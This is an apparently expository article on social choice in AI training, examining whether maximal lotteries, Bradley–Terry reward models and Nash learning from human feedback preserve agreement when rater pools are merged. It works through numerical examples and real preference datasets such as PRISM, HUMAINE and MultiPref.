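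Neither game theorem implies the voting theorem, partly because the theorems cover different domains. The game theorems are about solution concepts defined on large classes of games, but margin matrices produce only symmetric zero-sum games. Even if only one concept satisfies the axioms on the larger class, others could also satisfy them on the smaller one. A voting rule also takes raters' rankings as input and may use information that the margins leave out, as random dictatorship does.

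The term "clones" also means different things in the two settings. In the earlier example, every rater ranks b next to its paraphrase b', but b beats b' by 1/3, so they are clones but not duplicate actions in the game. In the six-rater pool made of a cycle and its reverse, all margins are zero, so all three responses are duplicate actions, but a and b are not clones because some raters rank c between them. Composition consistency also prescribes how clones divide their probability, whereas consequentialism allows any division.

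That freedom helps explain why the game theorems need neither continuity nor convexity. *Response to "A note on Brandl and Brandt's axiomatic characterization of Nash equilibrium"* (Brandl and Brandt, 2025) answers a proposed counterexample, a rule that selects every combination of strategies in which each action has positive probability. Consequentialism excludes this rule because a player must be free to move all the probability from one duplicate action to the other. The same argument excludes the game version of the relative-interior rule. In voting, the relative-interior rule satisfies both axioms, so the theorem needs continuity to exclude it.

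## Do trained language models inherit the property?

Most developers fit a reward model to the raters' comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. Others skip the reward model and train directly on the pairwise preferences, which in an idealised case produces a maximal lottery. Both approaches can preserve an agreement between two pools when the pools are merged, but they require different kinds of agreement.

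### Learning a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response y a number r(y), its reward. It assumes that a rater prefers y to z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer y, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable, which amounts to minimising a loss:

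L(r) = sum over comparisons of log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

Because the loss is a sum over comparisons, the merged pool's loss is L = L' + L'', where L' and L'' are the losses for the two separate pools. Suppose a reward function r minimises both L' and L''. Then for any other reward function s, L'(r) ≤ L'(s) and L''(r) ≤ L''(s), so L(r) ≤ L(s), and r also minimises L. If L(s) = L(r), both inequalities must be equalities, so s minimises both L' and L'' too. Reward functions therefore satisfy even the strong version of population consistency.

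This argument works for any pooling weights and any loss that adds up over comparisons. It also works if the reward model can represent only some reward functions, as long as that set is the same for both pools and the merged pool. If the developer adds a penalty for large rewards, the penalty must keep the same weight relative to the data after the merger. Averaging the loss over comparisons instead of summing it keeps that weight the same.

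*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) proposed a version of consistency for learned preference models that accounts for raters being only a sample of a larger population.

The rewards learned from two pools can be the same even if the pools disagree about every pair. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, with a penalty for large rewards, the learned rewards are the only solution to a system of equations that uses each response's average win rate. In the three-rater cycle and its reverse, every response wins half of its comparisons, so all three responses get the same learned reward in both pools.

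### From the reward to the model

The second stage trains a policy π, meaning the probabilities with which the model gives each response to a prompt. Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, τ·KL(π‖π_ref). Here π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the model before this training, and τ is the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The best policy has a closed form:

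π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/τ).

The ratio of π(y) to π_ref(y) determines the reward up to an added constant, and the loss depends only on differences between rewards. So if training on each of two pools produces the same policy, with the same reference policy and penalty strength, one reward function minimises both losses, and training on the merged pool can produce that policy too. In this idealised form, ordinary RLHF satisfies population consistency.

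Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward. Two pools can then train the same policy even if their reward functions agree only on which response ranks first. The argument from additive losses doesn't cover this weaker premise.

A result about Borda's rule fills the gap in one important case. Suppose we draw both responses in each comparison independently from a distribution D. Define the Borda score of y as the probability that a random rater prefers y to a response drawn from D. If comparisons are unlimited and each response can receive any reward, Bradley–Terry learning orders the responses by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace this theorem to Anderson and colleagues (2009), with roots in Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments.

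The proof is short. At the minimum, a small change in r(y) leaves the loss unchanged to first order, which gives

Borda(y) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z drawn from D.

The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

If both pools use the same D, the merged Borda scores are weighted averages of the pools' scores, so a response with the highest reward in both pools also has the highest reward in the merger. For example, if all pairs are equally common, b has the highest reward in both of the earlier pools of five and seven raters, and in the merged pool of twelve. The two pools' reward functions still differ, because b wins 60% of its comparisons in the first pool and 57% in the second. The maximal lottery for the same pools gives b a probability of only 1/5, so a model trained this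 way can preserve the pools' agreement without coming close to a maximal lottery.

The assumption about sampling is easy to violate. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) expresses the limiting Borda score as a sum of win rates weighted by the sampling distribution, so the score depends on what each response is compared with. If two vendors draw their candidate responses from different models, we can't simply average their scores.

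### When a shared favourite is lost

A reward model also has to generalise, which means that it can't set each response's reward freely. In an extreme case, it can represent only three reward functions:

| Reward function | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Second | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the win rates in the first and second pools exactly match the predictions of the first and second functions, respectively. Training on either pool alone then yields that pool's function, and both functions rank a first. If we merge the pools with equal weight and compare all pairs equally often, the average loss is 0.92 for either of these functions but 0.70 for the third. Training on the merged pool therefore yields the third function, which ranks b first even though 73% of the raters in each pool prefer a to b.

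The first pool prefers c to d by 98% to 2%, the second prefers d by the same margin, and together they split evenly. The third function predicts this even split, and its accuracy there outweighs its error on a and b. Actual reward models are far more flexible, but Halpern and colleagues report a similar theorem for rewards that are linear in fixed features of the response. Such a model can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second.

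Processing the labels before training can cause a different failure. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce each pair to a single label by majority vote before fitting the reward. Bradley–Terry learning then follows Copeland's rule, which violates population consistency. In the earlier nine-rater example, a has the highest reward in both pools (tied with b and c in the first), but c alone has the highest reward after the merger. A developer who wants to preserve agreement between pools should therefore train on the individual votes.

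### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the reward with a preference model. This model takes a prompt and two responses and estimates P(y ≻ z), the probability that a random rater prefers y to z. Two policies then play a game in which each produces a response, and the first policy's payoff is its probability of winning the comparison. Training looks for the policy with the best win rate against its worst opponent:

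maximise over π the minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π').

Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the solution is a maximal lottery. If a tie counts as half a win, π's win rate against π' is 1/2 plus half its expected margin. Halving every payoff and adding a constant doesn't change which strategies are optimal.

The theorem requires a finite set of possible responses, which a length limit ensures. It also requires the win rates for every pair to come from the same population of raters, with each rater equally likely to be chosen. Most datasets record only which response a rater picked, so they don't show ties. The theorem still holds if indifferent raters choose at random, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend randomising the order of the responses so that a habit of picking the first one doesn't distort the data. Halpern and colleagues add that the result applies to a fixed prompt and a game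 without a penalty.

Under these conditions, population consistency carries over to the trained model. If two rater pools lead to the same policy, that policy is also a solution for the merged pool.

Part of this still holds when the network can't represent every possible policy. Suppose a policy wins at least half the time in each pool against every policy the network can represent. Its win rates in the merged pool are averages of its win rates in the separate pools, so they are also at least 1/2. However, the minimax theorem no longer guarantees that such a policy exists.

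Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested whether training reaches the lottery in a simple case. They asked a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to name its favourite colour from red, green and blue, and generated 2,048 comparisons from simulated raters. When the raters' preferences formed the three-way cycle, a method from the Nash family produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. When blue was the Condorcet winner but red had the highest Borda score, the Nash-family method chose blue and RLHF chose red. These results fit the theory well, but choosing among three words is far easier than writing an answer. The experiments also used no penalty for departing from the reference model and did not merge separate rater pools.

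*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) extends these methods from one model in one game to models that learn from one another. A maximal lottery can emerge in this setting even when it isn't the target. The lottery is maximal for a weighted combination of preferences, and the weights depend on the network and the models' temperatures, so a group's influence need not match its number of raters.

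Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) apply the same game to choosing among language models in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*. Their method learns how the equilibrium depends on the context, such as a prompt or a user group, without solving a separate game for each one. When they pooled preferences over a set of coding prompts, GPT-5 was the Condorcet winner, but it received zero probability for some individual prompts. Population consistency allows this, because it requires a lottery chosen for every part to be chosen for the whole, but doesn't require a lottery chosen for the whole to be chosen for each part.

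### Adding a penalty for leaving the reference model

In practice, developers also keep the policy close to a reference model in Nash learning. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π‖π_ref) + τ·KL(π'‖π_ref).

Each player pays for its own departure from the reference. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) is one of several recent methods that aim at the equilibrium of this game. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains why there is only one, namely that the penalty makes the payoff strictly concave in the first player's policy and strictly convex in the second's. Both players use the same policy, π*, which is a best reply to itself:

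P(π ≻ π*) − τ·KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ P(π* ≻ π*) − τ·KL(π*‖π_ref) for every policy π.

Suppose two pools have the same π*, reference and penalty strength. If we multiply the first pool's inequality by its pooling weight λ and the second's by 1 − λ, then add them, the win rates average to those of the merged pool, and the penalties don't change because they are identical in both. So π* is a best reply to itself in the merged game too. Since that game has only one equilibrium, the merged pool selects π*.

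The penalty therefore restores the strong version of the axiom, which maximal lotteries fail. In the earlier example of the three-rater cycle and its reverse, each pool's equilibrium is the uniform policy if the reference model gives each response probability 1/3. After the merger, the uniform policy is still the only equilibrium, whereas without the penalty every lottery would be maximal.

The regularised equilibrium is known to be population-consistent. Ma and colleagues credit this result to a 2026 paper by Ezgi Korkmaz and caution that such guarantees depend on the form of the penalty. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* reports more generally that regularisation improves the axiomatic properties of the maximal lottery (there called the von Neumann winner), while Borda's rule still fails key axioms. Idealised RLHF is also population-consistent,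 so this property gives a developer little reason to prefer one method over the other.

### The penalty makes agreement rarer

The penalty also has a cost, which follows from the derivation below. The necessity part appears to be unpublished.

Against a fixed opponent π*, the win rate P(y ≻ π*) plays the role of the reward, so the best reply has the same form as in RLHF. At the equilibrium, the best reply is π* itself:

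π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·e^(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

Taking logarithms gives

P(y ≻ π*) = τ·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant.

If two pools share π*, π_ref and τ, the first term on the right is the same for both, so their win rates against π* can differ only by a constant that is the same for every response. The average of these win rates, weighted by π*, is the win rate of π* against itself, which is always 1/2, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes. The constant must therefore be zero, so both pools give every response the same win rate against π*.

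The converse also holds, because equal win rates make π* satisfy the same equation in both pools. A stability bound by Ma and colleagues already implies this direction for a class of smooth penalties. The bound limits the distance between two contexts' equilibria by the difference between the contexts' payoffs against one of those equilibria, so the equilibria coincide when that difference is zero.

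With m responses that the reference model can produce, agreement requires m − 1 equalities. A Condorcet winner doesn't reduce that number, although without the penalty it would reduce it to zero. Consider two responses, a reference that gives each probability 1/2, and a share w of raters who prefer a. The equation simplifies to log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = (w − 1/2)/τ, which gives:

| Probability of a | First pool (60% prefer a) | Second pool (80%) | Equal merger (70%) |
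|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 0.02 | 99.3% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| τ = 0.1 | 73% | 95% | 88% |

Both pools have the same Condorcet winner, but under any positive penalty they produce different policies, so the axiom doesn't restrict the policy trained on the merged pool. With a weak penalty, the difference hardly matters in this example, because the two separate policies and the merged one all give nearly every user *a*.

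Even a weak penalty can matter more for long responses. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can change the ratio of two responses' probabilities by at most a factor of e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 for τ = 0.1. The reference probabilities of two paragraphs can differ by much more than that. A Condorcet winner that the reference model almost never writes will then stay rare, however strongly the raters prefer it.

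The inheritance argument works for any penalty that is the same in both pools, including the general strongly convex penalties in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026). However, how often pools agree depends on the penalty. Under the KL penalty, every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability, so every response adds a condition for agreement. If the penalty is instead τ/2 times the sum of the squared probabilities, a Condorcet winner receives probability 1 whenever it wins each contest with at least a share 1/2 + τ of the votes. With τ = 0.05, two pools will therefore produce the same policy if the same response wins every contest in both pools with at least 55% of the votes. Ma and colleagues mention a quadratic penalty of this kind, combined with a term for deployment cost, as a common choice when evaluating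 models.

### Log-odds payoffs break the property

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two rewards is the log-odds of the win rate, log(P/(1 − P)). A developer might therefore consider using log-odds as the payoffs in the game. They are zero at an even split and change sign when the two responses swap places, so the game is still symmetric and still selects Condorcet winners. But log-odds are not linear in votes, and that is enough to break an agreement between two pools:

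| Win rate | First pool | Second pool | Equal merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| b against c | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| c against a | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| a against d | 70% | 39.75% | 54.875% |
| b against d | 39.75% | 70% | 54.875% |
| c against d | 39.75% | 39.75% | 39.75% |

Take the lottery that gives a, b and c probability 1/3 each. Its payoffs against a, b and c are zero because the wins and losses in the cycle cancel. Against d, its expected log-odds in the first pool are

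(0.847 − 0.416 − 0.416)/3 ≈ 0.005.

The total is the same in the second pool, which only exchanges the roles of a and b. The lottery therefore passes in both pools, and no other lottery does. In the merged pool, the payoff against d is

(0.196 + 0.196 − 0.416)/3 ≈ −0.008.

The shared lottery now loses to d. The merged game instead assigns probabilities of about 51% to a, 25% to d and 24% to c, while b drops from a third to zero. The cause is the same as with cubed margins. With ordinary margins, the lottery would lose to d by about 0.003 in all three columns, so the pools would not have agreed on it.

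Log-odds are nearly linear around an even split, so the failure occurs only when some contests are lopsided, and even here the numbers are close. Ma and colleagues' general framework allows any payoff that is smooth, bounded and changes sign when the two models swap places, so non-linear payoffs such as cubed margins would qualify. Their simplest version averages the comparison results and is therefore linear in votes.

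The same problem can arise when a developer trains a separate preference model for each of two vendors and then combines the models. Averaging their predicted probabilities with fixed weights gives the margin matrix λM' + (1 − λ)M'', so the proof of population consistency applies. Averaging their raw outputs, which are often log-odds, generally gives a different matrix, and a policy that is optimal for both vendors may not be optimal for the combined model.

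## What must two preference datasets share before they are merged?

For a merge to preserve a maximal lottery that two pools agree on, both pools must have judged the same responses, and each pool must have a single weight across all pairs. In practice, the pools must also share the same prompts, comparable instructions and one way of handling ties. Comparison data from two vendors rarely meets all these conditions, and simply combining the files can give a pool different weights for different pairs.

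### Uneven pair coverage

Suppose that in each of two pools a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. All three margins are 0.6 in pool 1 and 0.2 in pool 2, so each pool selects the uniform lottery. Pair coverage, meaning the number of comparisons a pool supplies for each pair, differs between them. The numbers are an illustrative calculation and don't come from a real dataset:

| Pair | Pool 1: margin | Pool 1: comparisons | Pool 2: margin | Pool 2: comparisons | Margin in the combined file |
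|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.6 | 900 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.56 |
| b over c | 0.6 | 100 | 0.2 | 900 | 0.24 |
| c over a | 0.6 | 500 | 0.2 | 500 | 0.40 |

Each pool supplies 1,500 comparisons, but the pools contribute unequally to the combined margin for a and b, which is (900 · 0.6 + 100 · 0.2)/1,000 = 0.56. The combined margin for b and c is only 0.24. The formula for three-response cycles then gives probabilities for a, b and c in the ratio 0.24 : 0.40 : 0.56, or 20%, 33% and 47%.

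This lottery isn't maximal in either pool, because response b beats it by 0.16 in pool 1 and by 0.05 in pool 2. No response beats the uniform lottery in either pool. The axiom doesn't cover this merger because pool 1's weight varies by pair, from 0.9 on the first to 0.1 on the second and 0.5 on the third.

The remedy is to compute each pool's margins, then average them. With weight λ on pool 1, all three margins are 0.2 + 0.4λ (0.4 with equal weights), so the merged pool selects the uniform lottery again. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* builds its pooled matrix this way. It divides each group's net votes on a pair by that group's own number of comparisons, then mixes the group matrices with one weight per group.

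Averaging by pool makes the result noisier because pool 2's 100 comparisons of a and b count as much as pool 1's 900. This raises the standard error of that margin from 0.026 to 0.051. A developer can avoid the trade-off by planning the collection so that each pool's share of the comparisons is the same for every pair. Some pairs can still have more comparisons than others. If pool 2 had supplied 1,800, 200 and 1,000 comparisons, pool 1 would have a weight of one third on every pair, and the developer could safely combine the files without averaging by pool.

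*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* sets the margin to zero for any pair that a pool never compared, which treats missing data as an exact tie. If pool 2 had no comparisons between b and c, c would be undefeated there and would beat the uniform lottery by about 0.07. The two pools would then appear to disagree only because pool 2 lacked those comparisons. The developer has to collect the missing comparisons or estimate them with a preference model.

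### Ties can create or hide an agreement

Discarding ties can produce the same uneven counts even when both vendors collect exactly 1,000 comparisons of every pair. Suppose raters may answer that two responses are equally good, and the developer throws those answers away. If the tie rates for the pairs in pool 1 were 10%, 90% and 50%, then 900, 100 and 500 comparisons would remain.

If the developer instead keeps ties and counts each as half a win for both responses, pool 1's margins shrink to 0.54, 0.06 and 0.30, and pool 2's to 0.02, 0.18 and 0.10. Pool 1 then selects a, b and c with probabilities of about 7%, 33% and 60%, and pool 2 with about 60%, 33% and 7%. The pools now disagree sharply, although they agree when the developer drops ties. The merged lottery of 20%, 33% and 47% is therefore legitimate, because each pool has a weight of one half on every pair and the two pools select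 different lotteries.

Counting a tie as half a win for each side fits the definition of a margin as a difference between shares of all raters. The developer can pick another convention, but both vendors' data must follow the same one, and both groups of raters must have had the same answer options. If one vendor forces a choice, its data will contain no ties, and its indifferent raters will add noise by choosing arbitrarily where the other vendor's raters would have recorded a tie.

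### A shared Condorcet winner survives uneven coverage

If response a beats every other response in both pools, it remains the Condorcet winner after the raw files are combined, and the maximal lottery still selects it with certainty. Its combined margin over any other response is a weighted average of two positive margins, one from each pool. That average is positive whatever the weights are, so the result holds even if the weights differ from one comparison to another.

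A mixed lottery lacks this protection because testing it against a challenger means adding up several contests. The uniform lottery breaks even against a only if its gain through c offsets its loss through b, and unequal weights on the two pairs upset that balance. A single response faces only one contest per challenger, so it needs no such balance.

As shown earlier, most exact agreements between pools will be on a Condorcet winner, so uneven coverage will seldom destroy an agreement under maximal lotteries. When the pools disagree, however, uneven coverage can change the outcome a great deal, because the vendor with more comparisons on a decisive pair effectively determines which option wins that pair.

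### The same mistake with a reward model

Reward models are more exposed, because they infer how two responses compare from how each does against a third. In the next example, also an illustrative calculation, no rater compares a with b directly:

| Contest | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Combined file |
|---|---|---|---|
| a beats c | 18 of 20 (90%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 618 of 1,020 (61%) |
| b beats c | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 811 of 1,020 (80%) |

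With only these two contests, the Bradley–Terry model can match every win rate exactly. If we set the reward of c to zero, the rewards of a and b are their log-odds of beating c. These are 2.20 for a and 1.39 for b in pool 1, and 0.41 and 0.20 in pool 2, so a ranks first in both pools. In the combined file, a gets 0.43 and b gets 1.36, so b ranks first.

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. Raters in pool 1 like both a and b much better than c, while raters in pool 2 are lukewarm about both. Nearly all the comparisons for b came from pool 1, and nearly all those for a came from pool 2. The reward model therefore scores b too high relative to a, because b's score mostly reflects the pool that likes both more.

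The earlier argument from additive losses doesn't apply here, because it requires the pools to share a whole reward function and these pools share only an order. The result about Borda scores doesn't apply either, because it requires both pools to draw their comparisons from the same distribution.

Averaging by pool works here too. With equal weights, a beats c in 75% of comparisons and b beats c in 67.5%, so a stays first, as it would under any other weights. In training, a developer can get the same effect by dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its pool supplied for that pair. A maximal lottery computed from the combined file would not rank b first, but it would not single out a either. With the missing margin set to zero, a and b tie, and every mixture of the two is maximal in both pools and in the merged data.

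### Datasets in which raters write their own prompts

The first condition is that pools judge the same items, and public datasets with information about their raters often fail it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, and 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, received answers from up to four models and scored each answer on a slider. Even participants who asked the same question scored different answers, as did the seven religious and seven irreligious participants in one cluster of prompts asking whether God exists.

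The alternatives that different groups share are therefore the models. A developer can still compute margins between models for each group, and the linearity proof applies to them, but each margin reflects both what the group prefers and what it chose to ask. Kirk and colleagues found that older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones, and that participants outside the US asked about abortion less often than those in it. Topics also affect the results. One model, zephyr-7b, ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones. Two groups that agree on a model may no longer agree if the developer later keeps only the prompts on one topic.

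Participants in HUMAINE, a newer and larger dataset, also chose their own topics. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work at the recruitment platform Prolific, describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They had 23,404 participants in the US and UK compare 28 models, with 22 demographic groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics within each country. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, but self-chosen topics make it hard to tell whether older people want different answers or ask different questions.

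HUMAINE also shows how a study's design can produce uneven coverage. Each group had its own tournament, in which an algorithm picked the pairs of models whose outcome was most uncertain given the votes so far. This ranks models within a group efficiently, but it makes the group's pair coverage depend on its earlier votes. Groups with different preferences will tend to compare different pairs, so adding up raw votes across groups risks the problem in the first example.

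The groups also overlap, whereas the axiom assumes that two pools have no rater in common. A Hispanic Democrat aged 18 to 34 could take part in three tournaments, so a developer who merges all 22 groups would count that person up to three times.

Petrova and colleagues fit one statistical model to all the comparisons instead of adding up raw votes. Each language model has a general skill plus an adjustment for each demographic group, and they weight the adjustments by census shares. This gives each group one weight, as the axiom requires. However, the model averages skills on a log-odds scale, and the earlier example with log-odds payoffs showed that this can lose an agreement that averaging margins would keep.

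The instructions given to raters matter as much as the topics. When HUMAINE participants were asked to choose an overall winner, 10% of their answers were ties, but when the same people compared models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% were ties. Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and eighth for communication style. If one vendor asks raters which response is more useful and another asks which is better written, we can still average the two preference matrices, but the result measures neither usefulness nor writing quality.

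### Datasets in which groups judge the same items

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, took the opposite approach to PRISM. In DICES-350, one part of the dataset, 123 US raters from several ethnic and age groups each judged all 350 conversations with a chatbot. Removing 19 raters for low-quality work left 104 judgements of every conversation. Coverage is completely even, but the raters marked each conversation as safe, unsafe or unsure rather than choosing between two responses to the same prompt, so the data contain no margins. A second part, DICES-990, has raters from the US and India, but each saw only some of the conversations.

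Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, comes closer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) reports 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts. Only first-turn prompts are shared, because annotators wrote all the later prompts themselves. Ten annotators spread evenly over five countries would also leave only two per country.

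The format can also hide cycles in the annotators' preferences. Annotators picked the best of four responses and didn't rank the other three. Suppose a developer turns each choice into three comparisons, in which the chosen response beats each of the others. The margin of a over b then depends only on how many annotators chose a and how many chose b. For each prompt, the comparisons therefore never contain a cycle, and the response chosen most often is the Condorcet winner unless it ties with another.

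If four of ten annotators choose a, three choose b and three choose c, a appears to beat both b and c when only these choices are counted. But if the other six annotators all rank a last, a would lose to each by six to four in a pairwise vote based on full rankings. Two pools that agree in data that record only first choices agree on a plurality winner, and a maximal lottery computed from those data has plurality's properties.

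Zhang and colleagues also ran a separate survey that meets most of the conditions. It covered nationally representative samples from the same five countries, totaling 15,000 people. Each person saw a random 20 of 60 prompts, and everyone who saw a given prompt chose among the same four responses. Professional translators prepared the versions in other languages. Each prompt received about 5,000 choices, an average of 1,000 per country, and random assignment spread the choices nearly evenly across prompts. The only obstacle to computing true margins is that people picked just the best of the four responses.

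Their results also show why the list of candidate responses matters. They classified responses by the values expressed, such as religious tradition or individual autonomy. When they sampled four responses from a language model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained one that leaned towards traditional values. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Religious and secular raters may well select the same lottery from four secular answers, but that agreement could disappear if the developer adds a religious answer.

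Researchers who want country-specific data often give up shared prompts. To compare Community Alignment with its own multi-country dataset, *PLURAL* (2026) kept only the Community Alignment prompts that annotators had written themselves, because these were more likely to bring out values. That left 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil, so training on the combined rows would unintentionally give India a pooling weight of 62%. PLURAL's own data are almost evenly balanced between the two countries, with 18,096 and 18,157 rows.

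According to Zhang and colleagues, PRISM and HH (an older, widely used dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons) each have one annotator per prompt. No pair of responses has votes from both pools, so a developer can't compute a separate margin for each pool. In practice, the developer can instead train a preference model on each pool and average the predicted probabilities, which replaces the missing votes with estimates.

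### Measured differences between pools and vendors

MultiPref is a rare dataset in which two kinds of raters judged the same pairs. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons among six models, so each pool has a weight of one half on every pair when the pools are merged. Jha (2026), an independent researcher, compared the two pools in the preprint *Whose Gold?*. On the 2,885 items where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the pools chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

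Jha analyzed only unanimous items because the two experts disagreed on half of all items, and on those items a tie-breaking rule decides the pool's majority. On the full dataset, the share of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on that rule.

Crowdsourcing platforms can differ even more than experts and crowdworkers do. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) gave the same five-minute survey to 50 participants on Prolific and 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with identical screening requirements. Its detection methods flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants as using a language model to answer. The gap is far too wide to be chance, even with such small samples.

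The task was a survey, not a comparison of model responses, so the rates may not carry over to preference data. If they did, a merged dataset would partly record the preferences of chatbots. Two vendors' pools might agree because their raters consult the same chatbot, and population consistency would preserve that agreement after the merge, whatever its cause.

The people on the two platforms also differ. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) collected fairness judgements through both and found Prolific's sample less conservative, less educated and more sexually diverse than Mechanical Turk's. An apparent difference between vendors may therefore be a demographic difference, and a developer who sets pooling weights by vendor is also weighting raters by politics and education.

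### Sampling noise and the claim that two pools agree

The axiom assumes the margins are known. In practice, a developer estimates them from a sample of each population and wants to know whether the two populations share a maximal lottery. When the lottery is mixed, samples can rarely establish that they do.

Pool 2 in the first example compared a and b 100 times, and a won 60. The 95% range for the true margin is about 0.01 to 0.39. If the other two margins are exactly right, the lottery's probability for c could be anywhere from 2% to 49%. Two samples of this size from the same population would usually produce visibly different lotteries. In about 2% of samples, b would beat a and become the Condorcet winner.

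These figures assume that each comparison comes from a different rater. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, so 900 comparisons could come from as few as 13 or 14 people, which would make the real uncertainty larger. Raters also don't agree closely on individual pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) measured agreement between annotators at 0.27 in the MultiPref dataset and 0.39 in the HelpSteer2 dataset, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

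A shared Condorcet winner is easier to establish, but only with enough data per pair. HUMAINE has 378 pairs of models and between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per group, or about five to seven comparisons per pair. Suppose one model has a true win rate of 60% against each of the 27 others. With seven independent comparisons per pair, the chance that it wins a majority in all 27 contests is about 1 in 10,000. With 100 per pair, the chance is 48%. Two groups could therefore share a Condorcet winner without it winning every contest in either sample. This is one reason to fit a statistical model that pools information across pairs and groups.

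Noise can also make two pools look more alike than they are. In MultiPref, the six models ranked in the same order under the experts' votes as under the crowdworkers' votes. But when Jha resampled the items, at least one model changed places in 28% of the samples. Changing the raters shifted the models' win rates by about two percentage points, which happened to be too little to reorder the six models, most of which were further apart. Jha estimates an 86% chance of a change with ten models spread over the same range. An identical ranking of a few models is therefore weak evidence that two pools agree.

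Errors in the pooling weights do less harm. A developer may have to estimate each group's share of users from a sample, but population consistency holds for every weighting, so wrong weights still preserve an agreement between the pools. If the pools disagree, the size of the error matters, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* bounds it. With five groups and 10,000 randomly sampled users, at most about 5% of the total weight is misplaced, with 95% confidence.

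A developer can also check whether a proposed lottery loses badly in either pool. Even a small sample can show that it doesn't, although it can't show that both pools select exactly that lottery. In pool 2, for example, the probabilities of the maximal lottery are very uncertain, but the expected margin of the uniform lottery against any response is known to within about 0.07, or 3.5 percentage points of win rate.

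## What happens when the pools choose different lotteries?

When the two pools select no lottery in common, as will usually happen in practice, population consistency does not restrict what the merged pool selects. The merged pool can then select a lottery that neither pool selected, and a small change in the pooling weight can overturn the result.

### A response that neither pool chose

Suppose each pool has three raters:

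| Number of raters | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a over x over b | b over x over a |
| 1 | x over b over a | x over a over b |

In pool 1, a beats both x and b by two votes to one, so the maximal lottery selects a with certainty. Pool 2 has the same votes with a and b swapped, so its maximal lottery selects b. But when all six raters vote together, x beats both a and b by four votes to two. The merged pool therefore selects x with certainty, although x had no chance in either pool.

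The obvious alternative to x is a coin toss between a and b, which gives each pool its choice half the time. In pool 1, x loses to a by a margin of 1/3 but beats b by a margin of 1, so it beats the coin toss by (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3. The margin over the coin toss is also 1/3 in pool 2. Each pool therefore prefers x to the coin toss, which is a good reason to call x a compromise.

No lottery can beat a merged pool's maximal lottery in both of the original pools. If some lottery q did, its average margin would be positive, so q would also beat the maximal lottery in the merged pool, which is impossible because a maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats. The merged pool's lottery also gives no probability to a response y if some other response does strictly better than y against every opponent in both pools. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proves a more general version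 of this, in which the developer is unsure of the margins.

How much support x needs depends on the weights. In the six-rater example, x wins whenever pool 1 has a weight between 25% and 75%. Now suppose each pool has 101 raters, 100 with the ranking in the top row and one with the ranking in the bottom row. With equal weights, x still beats a and b by 102 votes to 100 each, even though only two of the 202 raters rank it first. But x wins only if pool 1's weight is between 49.5% and 50.5%, so when the pools are this polarised, a small change in the weights can make the compromise lose.

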